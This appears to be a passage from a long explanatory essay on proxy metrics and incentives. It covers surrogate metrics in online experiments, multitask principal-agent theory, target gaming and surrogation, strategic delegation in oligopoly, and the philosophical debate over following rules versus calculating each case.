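Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define a metric's quality as the correlation between its estimated effect in an experiment and the true long-term effect. This is the ρ of the adopt-or-reject calculation. If r is the correlation between the true effects on the metric and on the long-term outcome, and k is the variance of the estimation noise divided by the variance of true effects on the metric, then

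ρ = r/√(1 + k)

Larger experiments reduce k, so the best metric depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose metric A has an r of 0.9 but is noisy, with a k of 8 in a small experiment, and metric B has an r of 0.6 and a k of 1.

| Size of experiment | Quality of A | Quality of B |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 16 times as large | 0.73 | 0.58 |

B is better until the experiment is about 4.6 times its original size. Tripuraneni and colleagues also combine several metrics, using the same mathematics as for finding the investment portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio. They assume that each new experiment is a random draw from the same population as the old ones, an assumption they admit is too strong for some applications.

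When the experiment also gives a noisy estimate of the long-term outcome, the platform can take a weighted average of that estimate and the proxy. According to *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026), the best weight on the direct estimate rises towards 100% as the experiment grows. A platform should therefore run many small experiments if its proxy is excellent, and fewer, larger ones if its proxy is poor.

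Correlating the estimated effects on a metric and on the long-term outcome across past experiments can make a worthless metric look good. Suppose none of the past changes had any effect, but users who click more also stay longer. Whenever chance puts more of these users in the treatment group, the estimated effects on clicks and retention will both be positive, so they will be correlated across experiments. Analysts can avoid this by randomly splitting each experiment's users in half, then estimating the effect on clicks from one half and the effect on retention from the other.

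Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, checked how well early data would have guided decisions at Netflix. For 1,098 variants of the company's personalisation algorithms, they used a surrogate index to predict a metric's average daily value over 63 days from its first 14 days. A variant qualified for launch if its effect was positive and statistically significant. Of the variants that qualified on the index, 79% also qualified on the 63-day result. These made up 65% of all the variants that qualified on the 63-day result. No variant that qualified on the index was significantly harmful over the 63 days.

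Zhang and colleagues also report that the two methods reached the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Even a rule that never found a significant effect would have agreed 79% of the time, because 79% of the 63-day results were not significant. The 95% figure also doesn't fit the paper's other figures. If 86.5% of the index's results were not significant, the two methods must have disagreed on at least 7.5% of variants. The two estimates also share some of their random errors, because the first 14 days are part of the 63 and come from the same users.

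The case for the shorter tests is still fairly good. With a recall of 65%, Netflix would need about 53% more tests to launch as many improvements as with the longer tests, and shortening each test from two months to two weeks would let it run up to four times as many. This assumes that the extra ideas are as good as the earlier ones and that testing them takes few resources.

Netflix has since compared whole decision rules. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) estimates what several launch rules would have returned over 123 past tests. A rule based on a new proxy metric did better than the existing rule, so Netflix adopted the metric and later computed it for 257 tests. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024), from the video platform ShareChat, instead uses past experiments to count each metric's errors, including significant results in the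 wrong direction.

Such reversals seem to be uncommon. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that short-term and long-term effects usually have the same sign, and that the short-term value of the long-term metric is often hard to beat as a proxy. They also preferred simple metrics, because managers lose trust in an index if nobody can explain why it moved.

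The exceptions often involve the quality of content. Facebook switched off some ranking penalties, including those for clickbait, for a random group of users. Most measures of that group's activity were higher after a month but lower after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group. A platform that maximised short-term activity would have made the wrong choice in both cases.

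Optimising for a good metric can also make it unreliable. One participant gave the example of a platform that finds a correlation between engagement at 7 days and at 60 days, then sends users a notification every 7 days. Engagement at 7 days rises, but past experiments provide no evidence about whether a rise produced this way will last. Participants therefore thought a metric is reliable only for experiments similar to those that established it.

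Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating an early metric requires at least some long experiments, although even a few can show how well an existing metric forecasts. Learning a new index from experiments alone requires at least as many long experiments as the index has components, and many platforms have too few. The long experiments they do have are also a biased selection, because teams tend to stop obviously bad changes early. As a result, platforms know more about how well their metrics predict benefits than about how well they predict harm.

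## Proxies that change how other people act

When an organisation pays people according to a proxy, they change what they do, so the proxy may stop tracking true value. In the earlier library example, the library moved hours from helping visitors to lending. If it instead pays staff a bonus for every loan, they may work longer, but they also have a reason to neglect visitors who need help. Competitors respond to incentives too, so rewarding a manager for something other than profit can be profitable.

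### Paying for one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Most earlier models had a single task and could not easily explain why so many employers pay a flat wage even when they can measure output well.

In the simplest version, the employee receives a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured output. An hour on either task is equally tiring, and she is happy to work a certain number of hours without any bonus. With a flat wage, she doesn't mind how she divides those hours, so she follows the employer's instructions. With a bonus, however small, the measured task pays more for the same effort, so she spends all her time on it. If the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured task, a flat wage is better than any bonus.

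Suppose the library's staff willingly work 40 hours a week, and true value is again √x + √y for x hours of lending and y hours of help. With a flat wage, the library can ask for 20 hours of each, which is worth 8.94, or keep the old split of 4 hours of lending and 36 of help, which is worth 8. With a bonus for loans, nobody helps visitors, so the staff would have to work 64 hours on lending to match the old split and 80 to match the best one. These figures don't subtract anything for the extra effort.

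This argument depends on people doing useful work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that employees enjoy working up to a point, whereas in earlier models they typically did nothing unless paid for results. If the staff worked only 10 hours a week on a flat wage, the best split between lending and help would be worth 4.47. If a bonus got them to spend 40 hours on lending, their work would be worth 6.32, so the library might well prefer the bonus despite losing all the help.

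### How large the bonus should be

Tasks are rarely perfect substitutes, so a bonus for one task usually reduces effort on another without eliminating it. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the example of teaching, where test scores measure pupils' basic skills but not their higher-order thinking.

Let B₁ be the value of an extra hour spent on basic skills and B₂ the value of an extra hour spent on thinking. Each hour that a bonus adds to basic skills takes s hours from thinking, so pupils gain B₁ − sB₂. The teacher keeps adding hours until the last one is just worth the bonus to her, so that hour costs her effort worth α, the size of the bonus. The small reduction in hours on thinking doesn't change her effort cost, because she had already chosen the number that suited her best. The net gain from a slightly larger bonus is therefore proportional to

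B₁ − sB₂ − α

This is zero when α = B₁ − sB₂, which is the best bonus if the teacher doesn't mind risk. If she does, noise in the test scores makes her income uncertain and the best bonus is smaller:

α = (B₁ − sB₂) / (1 + rσ²D)

Here r is her risk aversion, σ² is the variance of the noise, and D is how much the bonus must rise to add one hour of basic skills.

For example, let B₁ be 3, B₂ be 4 and s be 0.5, and ignore risk. A teacher on a flat wage spends 10 hours on each task, and raising the bonus by 1 adds 1.33 hours on basic skills and removes 0.67 hours on thinking.

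| Bonus per hour of basic skills | Hours on basic skills | Hours on thinking | Value to pupils | Cost of the teacher's extra effort | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 70.0 | 0 | 70.0 |
| 1 | 11.3 | 9.3 | 71.3 | 0.7 | 70.7 |
| 2 | 12.7 | 8.7 | 72.7 | 2.7 | 70.0 |
| 3 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 74.0 | 6.0 | 68.0 |

The last column matters because the school has to compensate the teacher for her extra effort, or she will look for another job. A small bonus helps a little. But a school that forgot about thinking skills would set the bonus at 3, the full value of an hour of basic skills, and end up 2 worse off than with a flat wage.

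The result is sensitive to s. Once s exceeds 0.75, even pupils lose from a bonus. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, s is negative and the best bonus is above 3. Someone can therefore accept the whole model and still support test-based pay, if they believe the two kinds of teaching compete less for a teacher's time than opponents of such pay think.

### What employers do

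The model implies that an employer should offer weaker incentives for one task when the others are harder to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this explains why contracts for home remodelling seldom reward finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A homeowner can't easily specify or check the quality of the work, so a builder in a hurry could skimp on it. Commercial construction is more standardised, and its contracts often do reward finishing on time. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a simpler explanation, that homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would void any deadline.

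Fast food offers a sharper comparison, between franchised and company-owned restaurants that were otherwise very similar. At the time, chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales, so they kept at least 90% of any extra revenue. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentive for sales or profit. In the model, ownership explains the difference. A franchisee who neglects her restaurant reduces the value of her own asset, so a strong incentive to sell doesn't tempt her to run it down. A salaried manager with the same incentive would have much less reason to look after the restaurant.

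Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite research on electronics companies, which used their own sales staff in some districts and independent representatives in others. The best predictor of using their own staff was how hard it was to measure an individual's sales. These patterns fit the theory, but they don't show what would happen if a company changed how it paid people, because nobody assigned the contracts at random.

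An employer who wants strong incentives for a measured task can sometimes protect an unmeasured one by giving the two tasks to different people. If one teacher covers basic skills and another covers thinking, a bonus for teaching basic skills takes no time away from teaching thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should group the tasks that are easiest to measure into one job and those that are hardest to measure into the other, even when the two employees are equally good at everything. Another option is to restrict competing activities. An employer can let a salesperson on commission do some personal business during working hours, because the commission already draws her attention to selling, but has more reason to forbid it for an office worker on a flat wage.

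### Gaming a target

People can also raise a measure without doing more of the work it is meant to measure. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's framework, manipulation that wastes resources is another reason to weaken incentives, and can justify the same bonus as noise in the measure would.

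People are especially tempted to manipulate their results when reaching a target earns a bonus. Suppose an employee has made 19 sales and would receive 10 for making 20. Inventing one sale would earn her 10. If she earned 0.5 for every sale instead, 20 sales would still pay 10, but the invented one would add only 0.5. She can also game the target without lying. If she would normally make 18 sales in each of two months, she can delay two from the first month to the second and report 16 and 20, which earns her a bonus although total sales are the same. This matters because quota bonuses and commissions are the two most common incentive plans, according to Kishore, Rao and colleagues, who compared them in a field study with 14,000 monthly observations.

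*Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants solved anagrams for seven rounds and claimed payment for the words they had made. Some earned a fixed amount per word, some a bonus for reaching a target, and some a bonus for beating other participants. The three groups made statistically indistinguishable numbers of correct words. But participants with a target claimed more words they had not made, did so in more rounds, and were more likely to do so at least once. The target therefore made the reports less accurate without increasing real output. The experiment compared the target only with other incentives, so participants might still have done less on a flat wage.

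Incentives can also work better when people don't fully understand them. *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (Huffman and Raymond, 2023) reports field and laboratory experiments with workers whose pay scheme was complex enough to hide some of its features. The workers put in more effort than fully rational workers would have, which improved efficiency. The scheme therefore produced more true value partly because workers failed to maximise their pay. This is good for the employer, but some workers would presumably have preferred to work less had they understood the scheme. The benefit may also fade as they learn how it works.

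### When managers mistake the measure for the goal

Someone who games a target knows that the measure and the goal are different. Accounting researchers call it surrogation when managers forget this difference. For example, a manager asked to improve customer satisfaction may start to treat the survey score as satisfaction itself.

*Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) introduced the term and tested for the effect in two experiments. As predicted, managers surrogated most when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal, and less when it depended on several measures of the same goal. They kept favouring the measure after the incentive had ended, and even when doing so would lower their pay, so they were not simply maximising their income.

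The proposed explanation is attribute substitution, in which people unknowingly answer an easier question in place of a hard one. For example, a manager asked whether the strategy is working might instead answer whether the score has gone up. With several measures, managers can less easily substitute a single number for the goal, and conflicts between the measures may remind them that each is imperfect.

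Later experiments have extended this work without repeating its original design. *Surrogation* finds that managers surrogate when a measure is merely present, even if their pay doesn't depend on it. It also supports the idea that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the goal apart. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* finds from brain scans that people process measures much as they process concrete words, and strategic goals much as they process abstract ones. This is consistent with measures being easier to think about, but it doesn't show how much worse managers' decisions become.

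Some remedies have worked in experiments. The researchers who coined the term later found that managers surrogated less if they had chosen the strategy themselves, but that discussing the options without choosing did not help. *Let Me Explain!*, in Strategic Finance, describes an experiment by Jeremiah Bentley in which people who could explain their decisions in words distorted them less to suit the measure, and were less likely to mistake the measure for what it represented.

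Surrogation makes other failures harder to correct. Neth's rule for an incomplete proxy is to stop when true value begins to fall, but this only works if someone is still tracking true value. If the library's staff have come to think good service means more loans, they will see rising loans as an improvement even as the hours of help fall to zero. Changing their bonus might not be enough to bring the hours back.

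### When a manager who maximises profit earns less

The incentives described so far caused harm by directing effort to the wrong place, but in competition between firms, their power to change behaviour can be an advantage. In 1985, John Vickers showed that an owner who cares only about profit can gain by hiring a manager with a different objective. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked out which incentives competing owners would give their managers.

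Suppose two firms sell the same product, and price minus unit cost equals 12 minus their total output. If they produce q₁ and q₂, the first firm's profit is

q₁ × (12 − q₁ − q₂)

For any given q₂, this is highest when q₁ = (12 − q₂)/2. The same holds for the other firm, so when both managers maximise profit, each produces 4 and earns 16.

Now suppose the first owner also pays the manager 3 for each unit sold. The manager maximises q₁ × (15 − q₁ − q₂), so chooses q₁ = (15 − q₂)/2. The rival still follows its old formula, and solving the two equations gives outputs of 6 and 3. Price minus cost falls to 3, so the first firm earns 18 and the rival earns 9. The bonus does not reduce the first owner's profit, because the owner can cut the manager's fixed salary by the same amount.

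The owner earns more profit even though the manager isn't maximising profit, entirely because the rival sees that the first firm will produce a lot and cuts its own output from 4 to 3. If the rival didn't know about the bonus and kept producing 4, the first manager would produce 5.5, and the firm would earn 13.75, less than the 16 it would earn without the bonus.

The second owner can do the same. If the bonuses are b₁ and b₂, the first firm's profit is

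(12 + 2b₁ − b₂)(12 − b₁ − b₂)/9

The best b₁ is 3 − b₂/4. When both owners choose their best response to each other, both bonuses are 2.4.

| Bonus per unit, first / second firm | Output | Price minus cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 4 / 4 | 4 | 16 / 16 |
| 3 / 0 | 6 / 3 | 3 | 18 / 9 |
| 2.4 / 0 | 5.6 / 3.2 | 3.2 | 17.92 / 10.24 |
| 2.4 / 2.4 | 4.8 / 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 / 11.52 |

Both firms end up earning 4.48 less than if neither had introduced a bonus, but neither gains by dropping its bonus alone, because its profit would fall from 11.52 to 10.24. An owner whose firm had earned 16 for years by maximising profit could therefore have good reason to change, see profit rise to 18, and then end up below the old level once the rival had responded. The record of 16 depended on how the rival paid its manager. (Customers do better throughout, since the price falls.)

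Fershtman and Judd's managers are rewarded for a mix of profit and sales revenue, which has the same effect as a bonus per unit. If the unit cost is 10, putting 24% of the weight on revenue makes the manager treat the cost as 7.6, as a bonus of 2.4 would. The distortion eventually shrinks towards zero as the number of competitors grows. In this example, the equilibrium bonus is about 1.07 with ten firms and 0.24 with fifty.

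### What the result depends on

The direction of the distortion depends on how firms compete. In the example above, a firm that expects its rival to produce more will produce less. If firms sell somewhat different products and compete on price, a firm that expects its rival to charge more will also charge more, so each owner wants a less aggressive manager. Suppose each firm sells 12 units when both charge cost, loses 2 units for every 1 it adds to its own price, and gains 1 unit for every 1 its rival adds. Profit maximisers charge 4 above cost and earn 32 each. In equilibrium, each owner charges the manager about 0.55 per unit sold, the price rises to 4.36 above cost, and each firm earns 33.3. Sklivas (1987) also found that delegation makes firms more competitive when they choose quantities and more like a cartel when they choose prices.

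An owner therefore needs to know which kind of competition the firm is in, since the wrong distortion loses money. The theory is also hard to confirm from contracts, because a firm may pay its managers for sales either to influence competitors or because sales are easier to measure than profit.

Both results also require rivals to know the manager's incentives and to believe that they will last. Fershtman and Judd argue that this assumption is reasonable, because firms seldom change these contracts, managers would learn each other's contracts through repeated dealings, and each owner wants the other side to know. But an owner has a reason to cheat once the rival has seen the bonus of 3 and cut output to 3, because the first firm would then do best by producing 4.5, earning 20.25 instead of 18. If the owner can secretly tell the manager to ignore the bonus, a rival who suspects this has no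 reason to cut output, and the advantage disappears.

Fershtman and Judd discuss another way the owners might avoid the bad outcome. If demand is certain, each owner can order the manager to produce 4. The rival cannot influence a manager with fixed orders, so its best output is also 4, and both firms earn 16. Fixed orders are less attractive when demand is uncertain, because owners want managers to adjust output to conditions that only the managers can see.

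### Why distorted objectives can spread

People may also have distorted objectives that nobody designed. *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) shows that in almost every game, and for almost every family of distortions, some degree of distortion gives a player a higher actual payoff because of how it changes the other players' behaviour. An evolutionary process in which players with higher payoffs become more common will therefore not lead to a population of payoff maximisers. This means that a common defence economists give for assuming that people maximise their own payoffs, that those who don't will lose out to those who do, fails in almost every game.

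The duopoly shows why such a general result is possible. If the first manager has a small bonus b and the rival doesn't react, profit is 16 − b²/4. With a bonus of 0.1, the firm loses only 0.0025, because near the best output a small mistake hardly matters. If the rival does react, profit is

16 + 4b/3 − 2b²/9

which is a gain of 0.13 for the same bonus. A small distortion thus has a tiny direct cost, but a much larger effect through the rival's response. If that response is harmful, a small distortion in the opposite direction will usually help, as it does when firms compete on price. The argument doesn't apply when nobody responds. A walker gains nothing from a distorted view of umbrellas, because the weather doesn't depend on it.

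Evolution can favour a distorted objective even though everyone would earn more without it. In a large population of managers who meet in random pairs, some might maximise profit while others naturally care about sales as much as if they had a bonus of 2.4. By the table, a manager who cares about sales earns 17.92 against a profit maximiser, where another profit maximiser would earn 16. Against a manager who cares about sales, the two types earn 11.52 and 10.24 respectively. Managers who care about sales do better against either type, so they become more common until they have taken over, and average profit falls from 16 to 11.52.

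Observation matters here for the same reason it does for contracts. Suppose everyone cares about sales and produces 4.8, and nobody can tell what anyone else wants. A lone profit maximiser then produces 3.6 and earns 12.96, more than the usual 11.52, so profit maximisers become more common and the distortion dies out. If others could recognise the profit maximiser, its rival would produce 5.6 and the profit maximiser would earn only 10.24. As in Newcomb's problem, the advantage of caring about sales comes from how others respond to the kind of agent they are facing.

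Heifetz and colleagues also show that payoff maximisation need not prevail even when others observe a player's preferences imperfectly. In the duopoly, suppose the rival has a chance w of seeing the first manager's bonus, and both managers know whether this has happened. The expected gain from a bonus of 3 is then 2w − 2.25(1 − w), which is positive only if w is above 53%. A bonus of 0.1 is profitable even if w is only 2%, though the gain is very small.

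People can also pretend to have a distorted objective. A profit maximiser who convinces a rival that he cares only about sales benefits from the rival's caution and can still choose the most profitable output. If this is easy to do, rivals will learn to ignore any sign of a distorted objective, and having one will no longer be an advantage. A published contract that the owner can't secretly change is therefore more useful than a manager's claim to care about market share.

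## Following a rule or calculating each case

A manager with fixed orders can earn more than one who works out the best output each month, because a rival reacts to the orders. Rules can also beat calculation when nobody reacts to them. Someone who decides each evening whether to drive after drinking, weighing the distance, the traffic and the number of glasses, would sometimes be right that a trip was worth the risk. But they would probably do worse over a lifetime than someone who never considers it, even if both care about the same things.

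Philosophers have discussed this mostly in relation to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Critics object that nobody could live by it, since nobody can predict how every act will affect everyone. The standard reply distinguishes a criterion, which is whatever makes an act right or rational, from a decision procedure, which is a method of choosing. Bales (1971) argued in *Act-utilitarianism* that such practical objections fail because they confuse the two. The cheapest delivery route is the one with the lowest total cost, however the driver finds it. Similarly, an agent can accept that the best option is the one with the highest true value and still choose by habit, by a timetable or on a friend's advice.

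Maximising expected utility is an incomplete procedure. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian, in *Expected Utility Maximization*, describe a cellist in a block of flats who must decide whether to practise late before a rehearsal. She needs a probability that the neighbours will be angry and a value for playing well, and the theory supplies neither. If her answers are inconsistent, she knows she must revise something, but not what.

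### From Mill to Railton

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill answered the complaint that people don't have time to calculate the effects of an action before taking it. He wrote that there had been ample time, since people had learned by experience what different kinds of action lead to over the whole past of the human species. Sailors don't do the astronomy at sea, because they carry an almanac calculated in advance. On this view, the ordinary rules against theft and murder are proven procedures. But a rule can also survive because it suits powerful people, and Mill thought the accepted rules left a great deal of room for improvement.

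Henry Sidgwick made the distinction explicit in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), where he argued that the end that makes acts right need not be the end people consciously aim at. If people produce more happiness by acting from other motives, a utilitarian should prefer those motives. He also accepted the awkward consequence that an exception to a rule might be right only if the person who makes it keeps it secret.

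In *Motive Utilitarianism*, Adams (1976) considers applying the test of utility directly to motives, as Jeremy Bentham had done. Adams's example is an art lover who visits the cathedral at Chartres and stays all day. From the standpoint of utility he stays too long, since he misses dinner, has to drive at night, and spends time on some carvings that aren't worth it. But if he had cared more about maximising utility than about seeing the cathedral, he would have kept checking whether it was time to go and enjoyed the whole visit less. The motive that led him to stay too long therefore brought him more happiness than the motive that would have made him leave on time.

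In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare divided moral thought into two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles that they have learned and feel strongly about. At the critical level, they work out the consequences in full to choose those principles and settle conflicts between them. An archangel with unlimited knowledge and no bias would need only the critical level, but human beings need both. Hare thought people should seldom trust critical thinking under pressure, when they have little information and strong reasons to deceive themselves.

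Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, applied a similar idea to personal relationships. His sophisticated consequentialist is committed to leading a life with good consequences, but need not always think about consequences. In his example, a man spends money on an extra trip to see his unhappy wife, although a charity would have done more good with the fare. The trip is wrong by the consequentialist criterion. But a man who could easily have stayed at home might be a worse husband and do less good over his life, so the husband who makes the trip may still have the best character available to him. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, uses the name indirect utilitarianism for views like Hare's and Railton's, which separate the criterion from the procedure.

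Cocking and Oakley (1995) think the indirect view doesn't make consequentialism compatible with friendship. Railton's agent no longer thinks about overall good when he visits his wife, but he is still disposed to change his life if the relationship fails the consequentialist test. In their view, that disposition conflicts with being a friend, and not only the conscious motive. If they are right, an agent who stops calculating may still miss goods that depend on unconditional commitment, as long as the consequentialist criterion governs his commitments.

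### When exceptions are hard to recognise

The philosopher J. L. Mackie listed six reasons for utilitarians not to calculate case by case. People lack the time and the information. Their own interests distort their judgement, and weakness of will may stop them from acting on a correct answer. Others will cite a justified exception as a precedent for unjustified ones. A morality that demands too much will have little effect on what people do.

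A calculation that is right most of the time can still be wrong most of the times it favours breaking a rule, and this can be reason enough to follow the rule. Suppose a rule gives the best result in 95% of cases. An agent who calculates each case flags 80% of the real exceptions, but also flags 10% of the ordinary cases by mistake. In 1,000 cases, the agent flags 40 of the 50 exceptions and 95 of the 950 ordinary cases, so about 70% of its decisions to break the rule are mistakes. It chooses correctly in 895 cases, while always following the rule would give the best result in 950.

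| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real exceptions | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Ordinary cases | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All cases | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The agent judges almost 90% of cases correctly, but only 40 of the 135 cases it flags as exceptions, about 30%, are real exceptions. If breaking the rule gains 10 in a real exception and loses 10 otherwise, acting on a flag loses about 4 on average. If the gain is 30 and the loss is still 10, acting on a flag gains about 2 on average. With a loss of 10, the agent breaks even on average when the gain is 23.75.

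How the agent uses the flags matters as much as how accurate they are. The next table gives the total over 1,000 cases, compared with always following the rule.

| Policy | Gain of 10 | Gain of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the rule | 0 | 0 |
| Break it in every flagged case | −550 | +250 |
| Break it only if a second, independent calculation agrees | +225 | +865 |
| Break it in the real exceptions and nowhere else | +500 | +1,500 |

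A second calculation helps so much because two independent errors coincide in only 1% of ordinary cases. An agent who repeats her own reasoning won't get this benefit. If she flagged the case because she wanted the money, she will probably flag it again, so she should ask someone with nothing to gain.

Other people's reactions can make following the rule the better choice again. When the gain is 30, breaking the rule yields only 1.85 per flagged case. If each breach also makes others trust the agent less, and that loss is worth 2, she does better to follow the rule. The case for breaking the rule also depends on 30 being the actual gain in real exceptions. An agent who takes this figure from the same calculation that flagged the case is likely to overstate it.

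The agent who ignores a flag is still maximising expected value, after allowing for her own mistakes. A donor who discounts an impressive estimate in the way Karnofsky suggests is doing the same.

### Rule worship and outdated rules

In 1956 the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart used the term "rule worship" to criticise keeping to a rule even when you know that breaking it would do more good. He was criticising rule utilitarianism, in which the criterion of a right act is that it conforms to the rules that would do the most good if people generally accepted them. In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, Hooker explains why consequentialists should prescribe a moral decision procedure dominated by rules. People who judge each act by its own consequences can agree with that and still deny that rules make acts right.

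The charge of rule worship has less force against agents who follow a rule even when a case is flagged as an exception, because the flag may be wrong. In this example, a flag raises the chance of a real exception from 5% to 30%. If breaking the rule gains 10 in a real exception and loses 10 otherwise, the agent should break it only when that chance exceeds 50%, so a flagged case doesn't justify breaking it. If the gain is 30 and the loss is still 10, the threshold falls to 25%, and the agent should break the rule when a case is flagged.

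Someone who has trained herself never to break the rule may be unable to act on an exception she is certain about. Railton could say that the act would be right and that she is still better off with the disposition that prevents it. Whether she is better off depends on what she would do without it. In the equal-stakes example, rigid obedience yields 500 less than perfect judgement but avoids a loss of 550 from acting on every flag. If she could instead reliably wait for an independent second opinion, the rigid disposition would lose her 225.

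A good rule can also stop being good when conditions change. Suppose real exceptions rise from 5% to 20% of cases while the agent's error rates stay the same. Two-thirds of flagged cases are then real, and acting on a flag gains 3.3 on average even at equal stakes. At those stakes, acting on flags breaks even when real exceptions make up 11% of cases. An agent who still assumes 5% will keep dismissing flags she should act on.

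She can detect the change by counting flags, without trusting any single one. Over 100 cases, she should expect about 13 or 14 flags under the old conditions and 24 under the new ones, a difference of roughly three standard deviations. But the count would rise by about the same amount if the rule were as good as ever and she had become twice as prone to false alarms, perhaps because the rule now keeps her from something she wants. To tell which has happened, she has to find out how some of the flagged cases would really have turned out.

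### Deciding whether to calculate

Calculation takes time and effort, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz shows that this leads to a paradox. Schwarz, in *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, considers an agent who can go left, go right, or first calculate which is better and then do it. In the simplest case, calculating has a fixed cost c. Let P be the agent's probability that the calculation will favour going left. If its result is independent of the state of the outside world, then

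EU(calculate) = P × EU(left) + (1 − P) × EU(right) − c

The average of two numbers cannot be higher than the larger one. Going straight to the better option therefore always beats calculating first, so it seems that no rational agent should ever calculate.

However, the agent must already know which option is better. A perfectly coherent agent who knows her own probabilities and utilities does know this, because her expected utilities follow logically from them. P is therefore already 0 or 1, and she would learn nothing new from the calculation. As Schwarz points out, this is why ideal Bayesian agents don't calculate expected utilities. People who wonder whether to calculate are not ideal in this way, and they can't learn from the standard theory what to do.

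A simple model of a less than ideal agent gives a more sensible answer. Suppose one direction is worth 6 and the other 4, and her instinct picks the better one 70% of the time. Going by instinct is worth 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.4, and calculating is worth 6 − c, so she should calculate if c is less than 0.6. If she will face the same choice 100 times, she can calculate once and then follow the result as a rule, as with Mill's almanac, and the calculation is worth doing if c is less than 60.

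The model compares two ways of deciding, rather than comparing "calculate" with "left" and "right". Schwarz considers this reply and worries that it leads to a regress. If the agent must choose a way of deciding before she can go left, she must presumably first choose a way of making that choice, and so on without end. People do make decisions, so the series must stop somewhere, and it's unclear why it couldn't stop one step earlier, with the agent just going left. He isn't convinced, though he leaves open that someone could repair the reply.

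In practice, habits stop the regress. A person might compare prices carefully for anything that costs more than a week's wages and buy everything else on impulse, without ever having chosen this method. She can later look into whether the habit is a good one, or leave that to somebody else.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, describes how one could compare decision procedures by fixing a set of decision problems, a level of cognitive ability and a time limit, then finding out which procedure gives the best average results. He adds that an act has the same results whichever procedure selects it, so a thinker's limits affect which procedure is best but not which act is best.

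However, averaging results requires some way of weighing them. One procedure may do better in ordinary weeks and another in emergencies, and Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, points out that weighing good performance in some situations against bad performance in others is what a decision theory is for. Maximin, for example, is the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Suppose an agent faces two choices. In the first, she can take 1 for certain or a bet that pays 3 if it rains and 0 otherwise. In the second, she can take another 1 for certain or a bet that pays 3 if it stays dry and 0 otherwise. Maximin leads her to take the certain 1 both times, for a total of 2, although taking both bets guarantees 3.

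Pettigrew doesn't think one bad case refutes Maximin, because it might do well enough in other cases to make up for it. He therefore asks whether each theory, when used to choose between decision theories, would permit choosing itself. Standard expected utility theory passes this test, while many of its rivals fail. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since a theory that permits everything also passes.

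The maximising criterion can favour a habit over calculation without failing its own test. Pettigrew assumes that an agent who uses a theory will always pick an option that the theory permits, so his test compares theories for agents who can apply them correctly. A person who can't apply the criterion reliably can still have good reason, by that same criterion, to use something simpler.

### Living by an incomplete list of values

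In 2009, members of the online forum LessWrong argued about whether people should run their lives by expected utility. A contributor writing as Roko accepted that a large enough utility function could describe what he wanted, but claimed that nobody could write it down. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome. Roko argued that if a person can't list most of the outcomes, no choice of numbers for the ones they can list will approximate the whole function.

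A commenter replied that nobody needs the whole utility function. A person can value particular changes relative to a default state, divide each value by the resources the change requires, and do more of the things with high ratios. Leaving some changes out doesn't affect comparisons between the rest.

That reply is correct about comparisons within the list, but marginal comparisons only reduce the problem of missing values, because the time or money may come from something that isn't on the list. Suppose someone values an extra hour of running at 12 and an hour of piano practice at 10. If she takes an hour from the piano to go running, she gains 2, whatever else she cares about. If she takes it from an evening with friends, which is worth 15 and isn't on the list, she loses 3. She could avoid this by valuing running relative to what she would otherwise have done, which gives −3. But to do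 so she has to think of her friends, and she is likely to forget them because they aren't on the list.

Another participant said he had done better by thinking through outcomes, likelihoods and payoffs, in matters from insurance to relationships. He warned against treating intuition as an authority, since it evolved in a very different environment and for ends that people may not share. Someone else replied that Roko worried less about the wasted time than about people thinking they knew what was valuable in their lives and forgetting the most important things.

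*Real-life expected utility maximization*, a later post on the same forum, advises against using the method in practice. It still defends expected utility as a standard, because researchers need one to judge whether a way of thinking is biased. On this view, a person who finds a specific way her choices depart from the standard should correct it, and otherwise get on with her life.

A critic in the comments asked when expected utility should guide a decision, and said that people who appealed to it to justify their largest goals ignored it when they booked a flight. The reply was that nobody needs precise figures to compare a mountain with a pebble. This works when the difference in size is well established, but less well when the larger quantity is a rough estimate, as in Pascal's mugging.

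### Newcomb's problem

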